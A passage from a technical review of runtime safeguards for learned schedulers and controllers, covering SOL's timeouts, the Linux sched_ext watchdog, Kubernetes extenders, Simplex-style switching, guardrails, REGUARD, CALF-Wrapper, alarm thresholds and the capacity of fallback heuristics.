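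Wang and colleagues built three agents with SOL. SmartOverclock runs the processor above its normal speed when that helps a customer's work. SmartHarvest lends out cores that customers have paid for but are not using. SmartMemory moves rarely used data to slower, cheaper memory.

| Agent | Longest wait for a prediction | Action without a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5 seconds | Return to normal speed |
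| SmartHarvest | 100 ms | Give all borrowed cores back |
| SmartMemory | No fixed limit | Leave the data where it is |

The time limit for a decision depends on how much harm a delay can do. Running a core at high speed for a few extra seconds only wastes some power, but a customer who needs a loaned core back notices a delay quickly. Even so, SmartHarvest waits 100 ms for a decision, although its model predicts only 25 ms ahead, so a core can stay on loan well after the model's predicted idle period has ended.

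The actuator also has a performance check that does not depend on the model. SmartHarvest, for example, measures how long customers' work waits for a core. If the longest waits exceed a threshold, the agent returns all the cores, and SOL halts the actuator loop until the problem is gone. This check can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but only after customers' work has begun to slow down.

Finally, every agent must have a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server's normal settings. The engineers who keep the service running can call this function at any time, without knowing how the agent works. It must succeed whether the agent is running normally, has hung or has crashed, and calling it twice must do no harm. Because SOL runs both loops in the same process, a crash of that process also stops the actuator, and then only something outside the agent can restore the settings.

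### What happened when researchers broke the agents

Wang and colleagues caused faults in the agents on a single server and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguard:

| Agent | Fault or difficulty | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings are invalid | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always picks the highest speed | Power use rises 268% | Power use rises 18% |
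| SmartOverclock | Model stalls for 30 seconds | Power use rises 36% | Power use rises 3% |
| SmartHarvest | Model learns from misleading data | Slowest responses take up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |
| SmartHarvest | Model stalls for 1 second | Slowest responses take up to 30% longer | Up to three times less harm |
| SmartMemory | Memory use changes abruptly | Meets its target 66% of the time | Meets its target 90% of the time |

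The two stalls test the separation of the loops most directly. In the SmartOverclock test, the model stalled just as a batch of work finished. An actuator that waited for the model kept an idle processor at high speed for 30 seconds, while SOL's actuator stopped waiting after 5 seconds and returned the processor to normal speed. In the SmartHarvest test, the model stalled just as a customer's demand rose. SOL's actuator had no information about the rise, but it gave the cores back when its time limit expired. The researchers chose the worst moments for the stalls, so a stall at a random time would probably do less harm.

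The test with a model that always picked the highest speed used disk-limited work, which gains nothing from a faster processor. Even with the safeguard, power use rose 18%, probably in part because the agent kept trying random speeds to keep learning. The same broken model did no harm to work that always benefits from high speed, so a fault like this could go unnoticed until the workload changed.

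SmartMemory aimed to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. The workload was hard to learn because it alternated between 150 seconds of activity and 80 seconds of sleep. With only the actuator's performance check, the agent recovered immediately from sudden problems but took several minutes to recover when the model stayed inaccurate for several rounds. The accuracy check on the model prevented these longer failures by switching to default predictions, so the agent needed both checks.

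These differences are large, and the safeguards added only about 90 lines to SmartHarvest's 1,900. But the researchers chose the faults themselves and set most of the agents' parameters by experiment. The tests are good evidence that SOL handles the faults its designers expected. They don't measure how often those faults occur in a data centre or how well SOL handles others.

### Linux's watchdog for custom schedulers

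The automatic fallback for custom Linux schedulers, mentioned earlier, is part of sched_ext. Since Linux 6.12, this feature has let people replace the processor scheduler while the machine is running. In *Merge tag 'sched_ext-for-6.12'*, Heo says its purposes include easier experiments, schedulers tailored to one application, and quick changes in production. The custom scheduler is a small program, called a BPF program, that runs inside the kernel.

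A sched_ext scheduler normally makes all the decisions for ordinary tasks, so no separate actuator can step in when a decision is late. Instead, *sched_ext* (Vernet, 2022) adds a watchdog that monitors whether tasks get to run. The kernel records when each task becomes ready, and the watchdog periodically checks the tasks still waiting. If any task has waited longer than a set limit, the kernel removes the custom scheduler. The limit is 30 seconds by default, and a scheduler can shorten it but not extend it.

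The watchdog runs at intervals of half the limit, so with the default setting a task can wait up to 45 seconds before the watchdog detects the problem. In an example from Vernet's patch, the limit was 5 seconds and the kernel removed the scheduler after a task had waited 6.478 seconds.

The watchdog needs processor time too, and a bad scheduler may keep it from running. Each core therefore uses its timer tick, a regular interrupt, to check when the watchdog last ran. If the watchdog hasn't run within the limit, the kernel removes the scheduler.

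The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* lists other events that restore the default scheduler: an internal error, the end of the program that loaded the scheduler, and the keyboard command SysRq-S. The kernel handles SysRq commands itself, so an operator can use this command even when ordinary programs no longer respond. A similar command, SysRq-D, only records debugging information and leaves the custom scheduler running.

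### When a scheduler blocks its own removal

Both the watchdog and the SysRq keyboard command need a core to run on, and the custom scheduler can tie up every core. *sched_ext* (Heo, 2024) describes how this could happen. When a core has nothing to run, the kernel calls the scheduler's dispatch function to get a task. Sometimes the task is no longer available by the time the kernel has moved it to the core, so the kernel calls the function again. A faulty scheduler could keep a core in this loop forever by supplying tasks that the core is not allowed to run. If every core got stuck this way, neither the watchdog nor the SysRq handler could run, and the system could not recover.

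Heo's fix makes the kernel leave the loop after 32 rounds and start a new scheduling cycle shortly afterwards. The watchdog can run in between. A correct scheduler may occasionally need more than 32 rounds, and the new cycle ensures that its tasks still run.

In 2025, developers connected sched_ext to two of the kernel's fault detectors. One monitors RCU, a mechanism that lets the kernel discard old data once every core has finished reading it. A core that fails to report for a long time causes an RCU stall, and some systems are set to shut down when this happens. Dai (2025), in *sched_ext, rcu*, changed the kernel so that it removes the custom scheduler first and delays the shutdown. The scheduler may not have caused the stall, but removing it is much less disruptive than a crash.

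The other detector looks for hard lockups, in which a core stops responding even to ordinary interrupts. It uses a special interrupt that a core cannot postpone, so it still works when the timer tick does not. Another *sched_ext* patch by Heo (2025) makes this detector remove the custom scheduler before taking its usual action, which can delay that action by one checking period. Heo considered the delay acceptable because the only other remedy for a hard lockup is a crash.

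Even after a fault is detected, the switch to the fallback can get stuck. While the kernel removes a scheduler, it uses bypass mode, in which it puts tasks in simple queues of its own. It must first take the waiting tasks out of the old scheduler's queues. Heo notes in an earlier *sched_ext* patch that on machines with 224 logical processors, cores competing for the same queue could stretch this step to tens of seconds and cause further failures. The timeout calculation above allowed 2 ms for switching, which would be far too little on such a machine.

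Heo first slowed down the competing cores with artificial delays, but Dan Schatzberg, another developer, found a case that the delays did not fix. If many tasks are restricted to certain cores, each core has to search through a long shared queue for a task it can run, and the cores block one another while they search. In a set of *sched_ext* patches from November 2025, Heo gave each core its own queue in bypass mode and made cores abandon their searches as soon as a removal begins.

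With separate queues, a bad scheduler could leave nearly all the tasks on a few cores, so the patches also spread tasks across cores while bypass mode is active. Heo tested them on a machine with 192 processors and about 20,000 tasks ready to run, all of which the scheduler had sent to one core. Removing the scheduler took about a second with the changes, but led to RCU stalls and hung tasks without them. In a related *sched_ext* patch, Heo (2025) also cut each task's turn in bypass mode from 20 ms to 5 ms so that every task makes some progress sooner.

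In July, Heo (2026) fixed another loop in *sched_ext* that could block the watchdog. The loop arose from a new feature that lets one custom scheduler hand some of its tasks and cores to another, called a sub-scheduler. If a sub-scheduler placed a task on a core it had no permission to use, the kernel returned the task, and a faulty sub-scheduler could send it straight back. The developers had assumed this loop was safe because a task that never runs eventually triggers the watchdog. But the code that returned the task took priority over the timer the watchdog needs, so only the hard-lockup detector could end the loop. The kernel now counts how often each task comes back without running, and removes the responsible scheduler after more than 256 returns.

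This fix is part of Linux 7.3, released on 18 October 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). The same version also often avoids removing a scheduler. Previously, if a task could run only on cores its scheduler had no access to, it waited until the watchdog removed the whole scheduler. The kernel can now run such tasks itself, using 2% of each core's time by default (*History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext/sub.c*, 2026).

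If too many tasks need this help, some will still wait too long. After about 4 seconds, the kernel removes the sub-scheduler whose tasks have recently used the most of this reserved time on the affected core. The watchdog would have removed the scheduler that owned the waiting task, even if another scheduler had filled the queue.

### External scheduling services in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs in groups called pods. To choose a machine for each pod, its scheduler filters out unsuitable machines and then scores the rest. Kubernetes' *KEP-1819* (2020) describes how an outside service, called an extender, can take part in both steps. The scheduler sends the extender a list of machines over HTTP, and the extender returns a shorter list or a set of scores. Developers can write extenders in any programming language without changing the main scheduler, so they are a convenient way to add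 a learned model. The design document recommends extenders only where latency is not a concern, because each call to a separate program takes time and the extender's data may be out of date.

In Kubernetes, the effect of a late answer depends on the step, according to *kube-scheduler Configuration (v1)*. If an extender takes too long to score machines, the scheduler ignores it and chooses using the remaining scores. If it takes too long to filter them, the attempt to schedule the pod fails. This difference makes sense because scores express preferences, whereas a filter may enforce a strict requirement, such as access to equipment that Kubernetes does not track.

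An operator can also mark an extender as ignorable, so that scheduling doesn't fail when the extender returns an error or can't be reached. The reference page doesn't mention slow answers, though a call that times out presumably counts as an error. This setting suits a learned model that only estimates which machine would be fastest. It is risky for a filter that checks for special equipment, because the pod could end up on a machine where it cannot run. The example configuration in the design document sets the option to false.

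Even if the scheduler ignores an extender's failure, it still has to wait for the call to fail. The configuration has no option to stop calling an extender after repeated failures, so each new pod can wait for the full timeout again. If every call timed out after 5 seconds, placing 100 pods one after another would take more than eight minutes. The scheduler calls multiple extenders in sequence, so their delays add up.

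Kubernetes handles delays more selectively in its own search for special devices. This search normally takes 10 to 200 ms per machine. If it reaches the default limit of 10 seconds, the scheduler rules out that machine and looks for another, so one slow search does not necessarily stop the pod from running.

A Kubernetes extender can also take over the final step of assigning the pod to the chosen machine. The assignment then depends on the extender, so prediction and action are no longer separate. A learned model is safer as a source of scores, because the main scheduler can work without them.

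### Preventing a hang and meeting a deadline

The three systems limit different kinds of waiting:

| System | Limit | Response at the limit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOL | Set for each agent, such as 100 ms or 5 seconds | The actuator takes a safe action | A crash or delay can affect the actuator too |
| sched_ext | At most 30 seconds, with up to half as long again before detection | The kernel restores the default scheduler | Shorter delays go unnoticed |
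| Kubernetes, scoring | Set by the operator | The scheduler uses the other scores | Every pod may have to wait |
| Kubernetes, filtering | Set by the operator | The attempt to place the pod fails | The pod has no machine |

The sched_ext watchdog stops a bad scheduler from hanging the machine permanently, but it does little for a task with a deadline in milliseconds. A task could exceed Saxena and colleagues' suggested limit of 100 ms hundreds of times without waiting the 30 seconds that would trigger the watchdog.

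Setting the watchdog's limit to 100 ms would not solve the problem, because detection could still take 150 ms and switching to the default scheduler would take more time. It would also be an excessive response to a single late task, since it would remove the learned scheduler for the whole machine. If each late decision in the timeout example above triggered the watchdog, the learned scheduler would lose control within about a second.

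When a decision is late, a heuristic should handle only the affected task, and the watchdog should act only if the whole scheduler stops working. A learned scheduler for Linux could use both. In scx_userland, one of the examples supplied with sched_ext, an ordinary program outside the kernel makes most decisions, while the kernel part directly dispatches tasks that must run on particular cores. A model could replace the outside program. The kernel part would then need a timer of a few milliseconds and its own heuristic, much like SOL's actuator, and the watchdog would deal with faults in the kernel part.

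Even SOL's limits are not strict guarantees. Wang and colleagues point out that the server can delay an agent's actuator, as well as its model, without warning. SmartHarvest returns its cores after 100 ms only if the actuator gets processor time at that moment. Where a missed deadline would be dangerous, the actuator needs reserved processor time or separate hardware.

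## How can a bad decision be stopped when it arrives on time?

A timeout doesn't stop a bad decision that arrives on time. The system can instead test a decision before carrying it out, which requires predicting its effects, or monitor how well the work goes afterwards.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known design for testing a decision first is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple controller that has been verified, and logic that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, sums up the aim as keeping the safety of the simple algorithm while gaining the features of the complex one.

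*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The system runs them in separate virtual machines, so a fault in the fast program cannot damage the slow one. The fast program may reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, the system checks that the list is in order, which is much quicker than sorting it. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is always correct, no matter what replaces the fast program, even a person sorting by hand.

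Scheduling decisions are harder to check because there is rarely a quick way to tell whether one is right. Sha faced the same problem with controllers and proposed a weaker check, which lets the system carry out a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller could still keep things safe afterwards.

To state this condition precisely, let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which no job has missed its deadline. The recoverable region R contains every state from which the simple controller, if it took over at once, would keep the system in S from then on. Let Δ be the time until the simple controller could next take over, including the interval between checks and the switching time. In state x, the switching logic accepts action a only if

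Reach(x, a, Δ) ⊆ R

where Reach is the set of all states the system might pass through during Δ, allowing for new arrivals, disturbances and measurement errors. If the system starts in R, this rule keeps it there. Whenever the complex controller proposes something unacceptable, the simple one can take over from a state it can handle.

A bad decision can make a deadline impossible to meet before any deadline has been missed. Suppose a job needs 6 ms of processor time and is due in 10 ms, but the learned scheduler chooses to run another job first, which cannot be interrupted. If the other job takes 3 ms, 7 ms remain and a simple rule can still meet the deadline. If it takes 5 ms, only 5 ms remain, so the deadline is lost as soon as that job starts. A check for missed deadlines would not detect this until the 10 ms had passed.

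Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The recoverable region is often difficult to calculate. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs of safety based on a function of the system's state. The function's value cannot cross a fixed boundary while the simple controller is in charge, so the states on the safe side are recoverable. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives a switching test from the function's Taylor expansion, which approximates the function from its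 current value and rates of change. The test takes little computing, so the switching logic can run it often.

These methods need equations that describe how the system behaves. Engineers have them for aircraft and generators but rarely for a computer cluster. The equations can also become wrong when a component breaks, and the test depends on accurate information about the system's state. Crenshaw used the Simplex pattern to rebuild the camera-based positioning for a laboratory's model cars, which had sometimes collided. In trials, the new version reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and cars stopped when their positions were too uncertain.

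Recovery can also take too long. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. For a scheduler, the definition of S should include a limit on waiting times, because otherwise a backlog that takes an hour to clear would count as recoverable.

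### Checking a plan before it runs

If engineers know the worst-case run time of every job, they can calculate what a schedule will do without equations of motion. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a calculation to check a learned scheduler for a platform with six accelerators, which are processors built to run neural networks. Some jobs recur at fixed intervals and have hard deadlines, which the system must always meet. Clients also send requests with soft deadlines, where a late answer only lowers the quality of service. Each job consists of sub-jobs, one for each layer of a neural network, and some sub-jobs must wait for others to finish.

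Before the system starts, it builds a reference schedule that contains only the hard jobs and meets all their deadlines even if every sub-job takes its worst-case time. The schedule covers a full cycle of the recurring jobs and then repeats. The system admits a new hard job only if it can build a new reference schedule that includes the job.

During operation, a reinforcement learning policy proposes a candidate plan every 5 ms. It gives each waiting sub-job a priority and an accelerator. It may run hard work earlier than the reference schedule does, or on a different accelerator, to make room for soft requests. A safety layer then compares the plan with the reference schedule up to a cut, a moment on each accelerator when neither schedule has a hard sub-job in progress. It accepts the plan only if it meets four conditions:

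1. The plan is possible. Every hard sub-job runs on a suitable accelerator and after the sub-jobs it depends on, and no accelerator runs two at once.
2. If the plan completes the last step of a hard job, it does so by the job's deadline.
3. The plan completes every hard sub-job that the reference schedule would have completed by the cut.
4. If a hard sub-job is left for after the cut, the sub-jobs it depends on that are in the plan finish before the reference schedule would start it.

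Together, these conditions ensure that the system can return to the reference schedule at the cut. It skips the hard sub-jobs it has already completed and runs the others in their reserved slots, so every hard deadline is still met. In Simplex terms, an accepted plan always ends in a recoverable state. If the plan fails the test, the system follows the reference schedule for that stretch and discards the plan's soft work. It also cancels any soft sub-job still running at a cut and loses the partial result.

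The safety layer uses a quick test that may reject a safe plan but never accepts one that endangers a hard deadline, because an exact test would take too long. Blanco and colleagues give the example of two processors with 10 units of time each and three jobs of 6 units. The jobs need only 18 of the 20 units but don't fit, because each processor has room for only one. With many jobs, finding out whether they fit is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

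Blanco and colleagues compared their scheduler with existing ones under two loads. The heavier load had four times as many soft requests:

| Average time between soft requests | Soft deadlines met by the new scheduler | Soft deadlines met by the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| 10 ms | 81.4% | 59.5% |

The new scheduler's advantage is small when there is spare capacity and large when there isn't. Under the heavier load, it also met 62% of deadlines for its worst-served client, compared with 30% for the best alternative. Alternatives that could not guarantee hard deadlines ran inside the same safety layer, so the figures compare the schedulers and give little evidence of the benefit of the safety layer, which works with any of them.

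To measure that benefit, the researchers switched off the safety layer. The learned scheduler still met 99.8% of hard deadlines and 81.4% of soft ones, while most of the other schedulers missed many more hard deadlines. Training had penalised the learned policy heavily for missing hard deadlines, so it rarely proposed a plan that the safety layer would reject. But it still missed one hard deadline in 500, which is unacceptable if each miss is dangerous. The safety layer prevented those misses while barely reducing the share of soft deadlines met.

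Running the policy takes at most 37.9 µs of each 5 ms period, or less than 1%, because the policy receives at most 64 sub-jobs at once and needs 592 clock cycles for each. If more are waiting, it gets all the hard ones and only some of the soft ones, with preference for clients whose service has fallen below target. The design also accounts for the time needed to prepare the input, check the plan and start the work.

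The guarantee assumes that no hard sub-job exceeds its worst-case run time, but the experiments use run times measured by profiling, which are not true upper bounds. The method also requires the hard sub-jobs to be known in advance. An ambulance service, for example, can't prepare a reference schedule for emergencies that have not happened yet.

### Guardrails for an operating system

An operating system usually has neither a reference schedule nor an exact model of its own behaviour. Saxena and colleagues note that even where developers build such a model, the real system may behave differently, so it still needs monitoring. They propose guardrails, which pair a property that should hold with an action to take when it doesn't. Developers would write both as short rules, and software would turn the rules into monitors inside the kernel. A monitor can run on a timer or each time the kernel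 calls a particular function.

Saxena and colleagues list six properties:

| Property | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | Each input has a similar range and similar quartiles |
| Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Measurement noise doesn't cause large swings in a network's sending rate |
| Decisions are legal | The model doesn't assign more memory than is available |
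| Decisions are good enough | A model that manages a cache does better than random choices |
| The model is worth its cost | It saves more time than it takes to run |
| The whole system stays fair and responsive | Waiting times for the processor stay within limits |

The four possible actions are to report the problem, replace the model with a fallback, retrain it, or lower the priority of some tasks or end them. Reporting suits early warnings, such as a gradual change in the inputs, while illegal or repeatedly poor decisions call for replacing the model. Retraining happens outside the kernel and is too slow to solve an urgent problem. It also needs safeguards, because a malicious program could trigger it frequently.

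SOL, described above, ties its checks to a single agent, but a guardrail can monitor properties that several models affect at once, such as fairness between tasks.

If LinnOS, the storage model mentioned at the beginning, predicts a slow answer from a drive, it withdraws the request and sends it to another drive that holds a copy of the data. The harmful mistake is a false submit, in which LinnOS predicts a quick answer and leaves the request at a slow drive. The guardrail disables the model if the rate of false submits exceeds 5%. In the researchers' demonstration, the average response time fell after the guardrail disabled the model, but it stayed higher in a system without the guardrail.

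The 5% limit applies only to false submits, not to the model's overall error rate. LinnOS can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a request that the first drive would have answered quickly. That error is harder to count because the system can't measure how the first drive would have responded. The demonstration involves one guardrail and one model, so it is only weak evidence for the wider proposal. Some of the other properties, such as fairness, need limits that depend on the hardware and how people use the system.

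### Rules learned from discovered failures

To write a guardrail, a developer has to know what might go wrong. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* presents REGUARD, a method that searches for a controller's failures in advance and turns them into rules. It looks for conditions with high regret, where

regret = result of the best heuristic − result of the learned controller

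and both face the same conditions. A search for poor results alone would mostly find network outages, in which no controller could do well. High regret means that a better result was possible.

A second reinforcement learning program generates conditions, such as a sequence of job arrivals, and tries to maximise the regret. REGUARD then compares the controller's decisions with those of the heuristic that did better, and learns threshold rules from the differences. These rules correct the controller in risky states.

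The researchers tested three learned controllers and found conditions in which each performed 43% to 64% worse than a heuristic. The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of this gap without retraining. The researchers then repeated the search on the protected controllers and learned new rules from the remaining failures. After three rounds, the largest average gap they could find for Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data, had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. Performance under normal conditions improved slightly, whereas retraining on difficult cases often made it worse.

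One of the three controllers, Park, is a load balancer for a group of fast and slow servers. When many small jobs followed a burst of large ones, Park sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. A heuristic that picks the server with the earliest completion time sent 81% of the small jobs to fast servers. One learned rule flags a small job as risky if the load is uneven, a certain slow server has a backlog, and a certain fast server would still be lightly loaded with the new job. Further rules then steer Park towards the fast servers. Engineers can read these rules to see what is wrong with the controller.

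Checking the rules is quick enough for all three controllers. Sage must decide within 10 ms, and checking them raised its decision time from 41% of that limit to at most about 50%.

Unlike Simplex, REGUARD does not guarantee safety. The worst failure its search finds is only a lower bound on how badly the controller can fail. If all the heuristics do badly in some situation, the regret is low and REGUARD misses it, even though a better policy might have succeeded. The rules also use only the current state, so they work only if that state includes everything relevant about the recent past.

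### Using the model's own forecast

Many reinforcement learning methods train a critic along with the policy to estimate how much reward the policy will collect from the current state onwards. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) introduces CALF-Wrapper, which uses this estimate to choose at every step between the learned policy and a fallback. The fallback must be known to bring the system to a goal and keep it there, for example by balancing a pendulum upright.

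CALF-Wrapper stores a benchmark, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. If the current estimate exceeds the benchmark by at least a fixed amount ν, the learned policy acts and the current estimate becomes the new benchmark. Otherwise, the fallback acts, except that the learned policy is sometimes chosen at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. Once the system has reached the goal, the fallback normally keeps control.

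The critic's estimate has an upper limit, so the benchmark can rise only a finite number of times. If the limit is 0, the first estimate is −100 and ν is 0.05, the critic can select the learned policy at most 2,000 times. The random turns also end. After that, the fallback acts alone and reaches the goal, however bad the learned policy is and however wrong the critic's estimates are.

Malaniya and colleagues tested six settings on four simulated control tasks, using policies at different stages of training and running 100 trials for each combination. The two strictest settings reached the goal in every trial. The looser ones gave the learned policy more random turns, and a weak policy could use up most of the trial. In the pendulum task, the loosest setting with the weakest policy reached the goal in 2% of trials.

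With a well-trained policy, CALF-Wrapper can do better than either the learned policy or the fallback alone. In the pendulum task, scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The fallback scored −373 and always reached the goal, while the learned policy scored −341 and reached it in 77% of trials. CALF-Wrapper, at its second-strictest setting, scored −203 and always reached the goal. But a poorly trained policy can still do a lot of damage on the way to the goal. In a task with an underwater vehicle, the same setting scored −1,889 with such a policy, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

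The basic guarantee is that the system will eventually approach the goal, with no time limit. It holds only if the fallback works from any starting state. CALF-Wrapper also does not detect violations of limits, so it would not stop a decision that overloads a power line on the way to a good state.

A scheduler's goal might be a short queue. But a scheduler may run for months, and the argument behind the guarantee implies that the learned policy will act only a finite number of times. Unless something resets the benchmark, perhaps at the start of each new backlog, the fallback would eventually take over permanently.

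### Setting a threshold

Most triggers compare a measurement with a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the system switches away from a model that is working well. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up because the system checks so often. One check a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% causes about 86 false switches a day. If each lasts a minute, the fallback runs unnecessarily for 6% of the day. If the model really fails once a month, there are about 2,600 false alarms for each real one, and operators will probably learn to ignore the alarms.

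A common remedy is to switch only after three violations in a row. If each check has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm and false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion, or about one false switch in 32 years at one check per second. But false alarms tend to come in groups. A burst of traffic can last several seconds and disturb every check in that time. Overlapping measurements have the same effect, because an average over the last ten seconds shares nine tenths of its data with the average taken one second earlier.

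Suppose 0.1% of checks still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 86 false alarms a day then form about 43 groups, and a quarter of the groups contain at least three. Requiring three in a row leaves about 11 false switches a day, which is a quarter as many as switching at the first violation in each group, but far more than one in 32 years.

Waiting for three violations also delays the response to a real failure by at least two seconds. A scheduler that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes 2,000 more in that time. If each check has a 90% chance of detecting the failure, the first three checks all detect it only 73% of the time, so the delay is sometimes longer.

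The two-second delay before switching is worth accepting if failures are rare and do little damage in that time, because it avoids dozens of needless switches every day. But if two seconds of bad decisions can cause lasting harm, the system should check decisions before carrying them out.

Each check also needs enough data. Suppose a rule like the one for LinnOS allows at most 5% false submits, and the model's true rate is a harmless 2%. If each check covers 100 requests and the errors are independent, chance alone pushes the measured rate above 5% in about 1.5% of checks, or about 1,300 times a day with one check per second. With 1,000 requests per check, this almost never happens. A quiet system may therefore need a longer measuring period than a busy one.

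To choose a threshold, a designer can run the trigger for a few weeks without letting it switch anything. Measurements from periods when the model works well show how often each threshold would cause a false alarm. The designer can then introduce faults to see how many the trigger detects and how quickly.

Very low rates are hard to confirm this way. One false switch a month is a rate of one in about 2.6 million checks, and a week of recording contains only about 600,000. Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system's behavior becomes clearer.

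### What each kind of trigger misses

A trigger can monitor the model's inputs, its uncertainty or its results. Checking the inputs gives the earliest warning because it can be done before the model makes a decision. The simplest method compares the range and quartiles of each input with those in the training data. Ranges can reveal a single strange value, while quartiles show a gradual shift in the whole workload.

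Checking each input separately misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, it could miss Park's failure, because the rule that flags that failure combines conditions that are each common in normal traffic. The rule counts a job as small if it is among the smallest quarter of normal jobs. A better check measures how far the whole set of inputs lies from the training data, accounting for how the inputs usually vary together, but it takes more computing and more data.

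Even a perfect check of the inputs cannot show whether the model's decision is good. A model can make mistakes on familiar inputs, and the right decision can change while the inputs stay the same, for example after an update makes a drive slower. The check can also raise needless alarms. An unusually quiet holiday may look nothing like the training data, but almost any scheduler can handle it.

Triggers based on uncertainty are meant to detect inputs that are difficult for this particular model. One common method trains several models separately and switches to the fallback when they disagree. The power network controller described earlier uses an uncertainty score in a similar way. These triggers miss confident mistakes. Models trained on the same data often fail on the same inputs, so they may agree on a wrong answer. Running five models also takes five times as much computing, which may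 be too much when decisions are due within milliseconds.

Triggers based on results, such as SOL's performance check, can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but they react late, especially when a decision's effects take hours to appear. They can also fail to detect rare but serious mistakes. Without its safety layer, Blanco and colleagues' scheduler missed 0.2% of hard deadlines, far below a limit of 5%. Setting the limit at zero would not help much, because the trigger would still act only after the first miss.

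Results can be poor for reasons unrelated to the model. During a surge in demand, response times rise under any scheduler, and switching to a heuristic may make them worse. REGUARD deals with this by comparing the controller with heuristics under the same conditions, but it does so in advance. A running system could send a small share of its requests through the heuristic and switch only if they do better than the rest. This works for web requests, but not for a power grid, where one set of decisions controls the whole network.

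The three kinds of trigger have different weaknesses, so a system can use them together, but their false alarms add up. If three triggers each check once a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they could cause about 260 false switches a day. Saxena and colleagues also warn that one guardrail's correction can violate the property another guardrail protects, making the system swing back and forth.

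## What makes a good fallback, and when does a fallback make things worse?

A trigger is useful only if the fallback performs better than the learned policy in the conditions that activate it. Those conditions are often difficult, with long queues, missing measurements, or bad decisions the model has already made. A fallback that works well in tests under easy conditions can therefore fail when it is needed.

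### Five requirements

1. The fallback can start from whatever state it inherits. When the model loses control, some jobs are half finished, others are on the wrong machines, and the queues may be longer than any in the tests. A heuristic that looks only at the present state usually copes. A prepared plan works only if the system can always get back onto it, as with Blanco and colleagues' reference schedule.

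2. It finishes within a known time, even with the longest queue it could inherit. A rule that checks each waiting job once may take 1 ms for 100 jobs, but it will need about 100 ms for 10,000.

3. It needs few inputs. If a rule uses five measurements and each is independently available 99.9% of the time, the full set is missing about 0.5% of the time. A rule that gives each server a job in turn needs only a list of working servers.

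4. It shares no cause of failure with the model. If both read server loads from the same monitoring service, a fault there disables both. A shared power supply, code library or software update can do the same. Amazon runs separate copies of its basic cloud services in different groups of data centres, with little or nothing in common, and avoids updating several groups at once. A scheduler can't achieve complete independence, because the model and the fallback control the same machines.

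5. It has enough capacity for the load. It must decide quickly enough, and its decisions must also be good enough for the machines to keep up. A heuristic that answers in a microsecond still reduces throughput if it leaves fast servers idle.

### How a weak fallback builds a backlog

Suppose jobs arrive at 90 a second. Under the learned policy the servers complete up to 100 a second, but under the fallback they complete only 80. The queue then grows by 10 jobs a second, so ten minutes of fallback leave 6,000 jobs waiting. When the learned policy returns, it can reduce the backlog by only 10 jobs a second, so clearing it takes another ten minutes.

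If jobs arrive at rate a, the fallback serves f, the learned policy serves m, and the fallback lasts for time t, then

recovery time = t × (a − f) / (m − a)

A small increase in load can make the backlog from a fallback permanent. At 95 arrivals a second, ten minutes of fallback leave a backlog of 9,000 jobs, which the learned policy takes 30 minutes to clear. At 100 arrivals a second, the learned policy never clears the backlog.

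Long queues also waste work. If users give up after 30 seconds, the fallback in the first example reaches this point after four minutes. By then 2,400 jobs are waiting, and anyone who arrives later will leave before the system reaches their job. Brooker (2021) describes systems stuck in this condition. They complete plenty of work, but for users who have already left, and the problem can outlast its cause. Users who retry make it worse. Eleven retries a second would raise arrivals to 101 a second, more than even the learned policy can serve, so giving control back to it would not end the failure.

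One remedy is to refuse 10 jobs a second, about 11% of arrivals, while the fallback is running. Discarding jobs whose users have left also helps. Otherwise the service needs about 12.5% more servers, assuming that throughput grows in proportion to the number of servers. It may have had those servers before it adopted the learned policy. If managers removed them because the learned policy needed fewer, the old heuristic no longer has the capacity that made it a safe fallback.

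### Mixing predictions with equal sharing

The theory of scheduling with predictions concerns how much a scheduler can gain from good predictions while limiting the damage from bad ones. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 paper, analyses a simple case in which all the jobs are waiting for one machine from the start. The scheduler can interrupt and resume a job without penalty, but it learns how long a job takes only when the job ends. The aim is to minimise the total completion time, the sum of the times at which the jobs finish.

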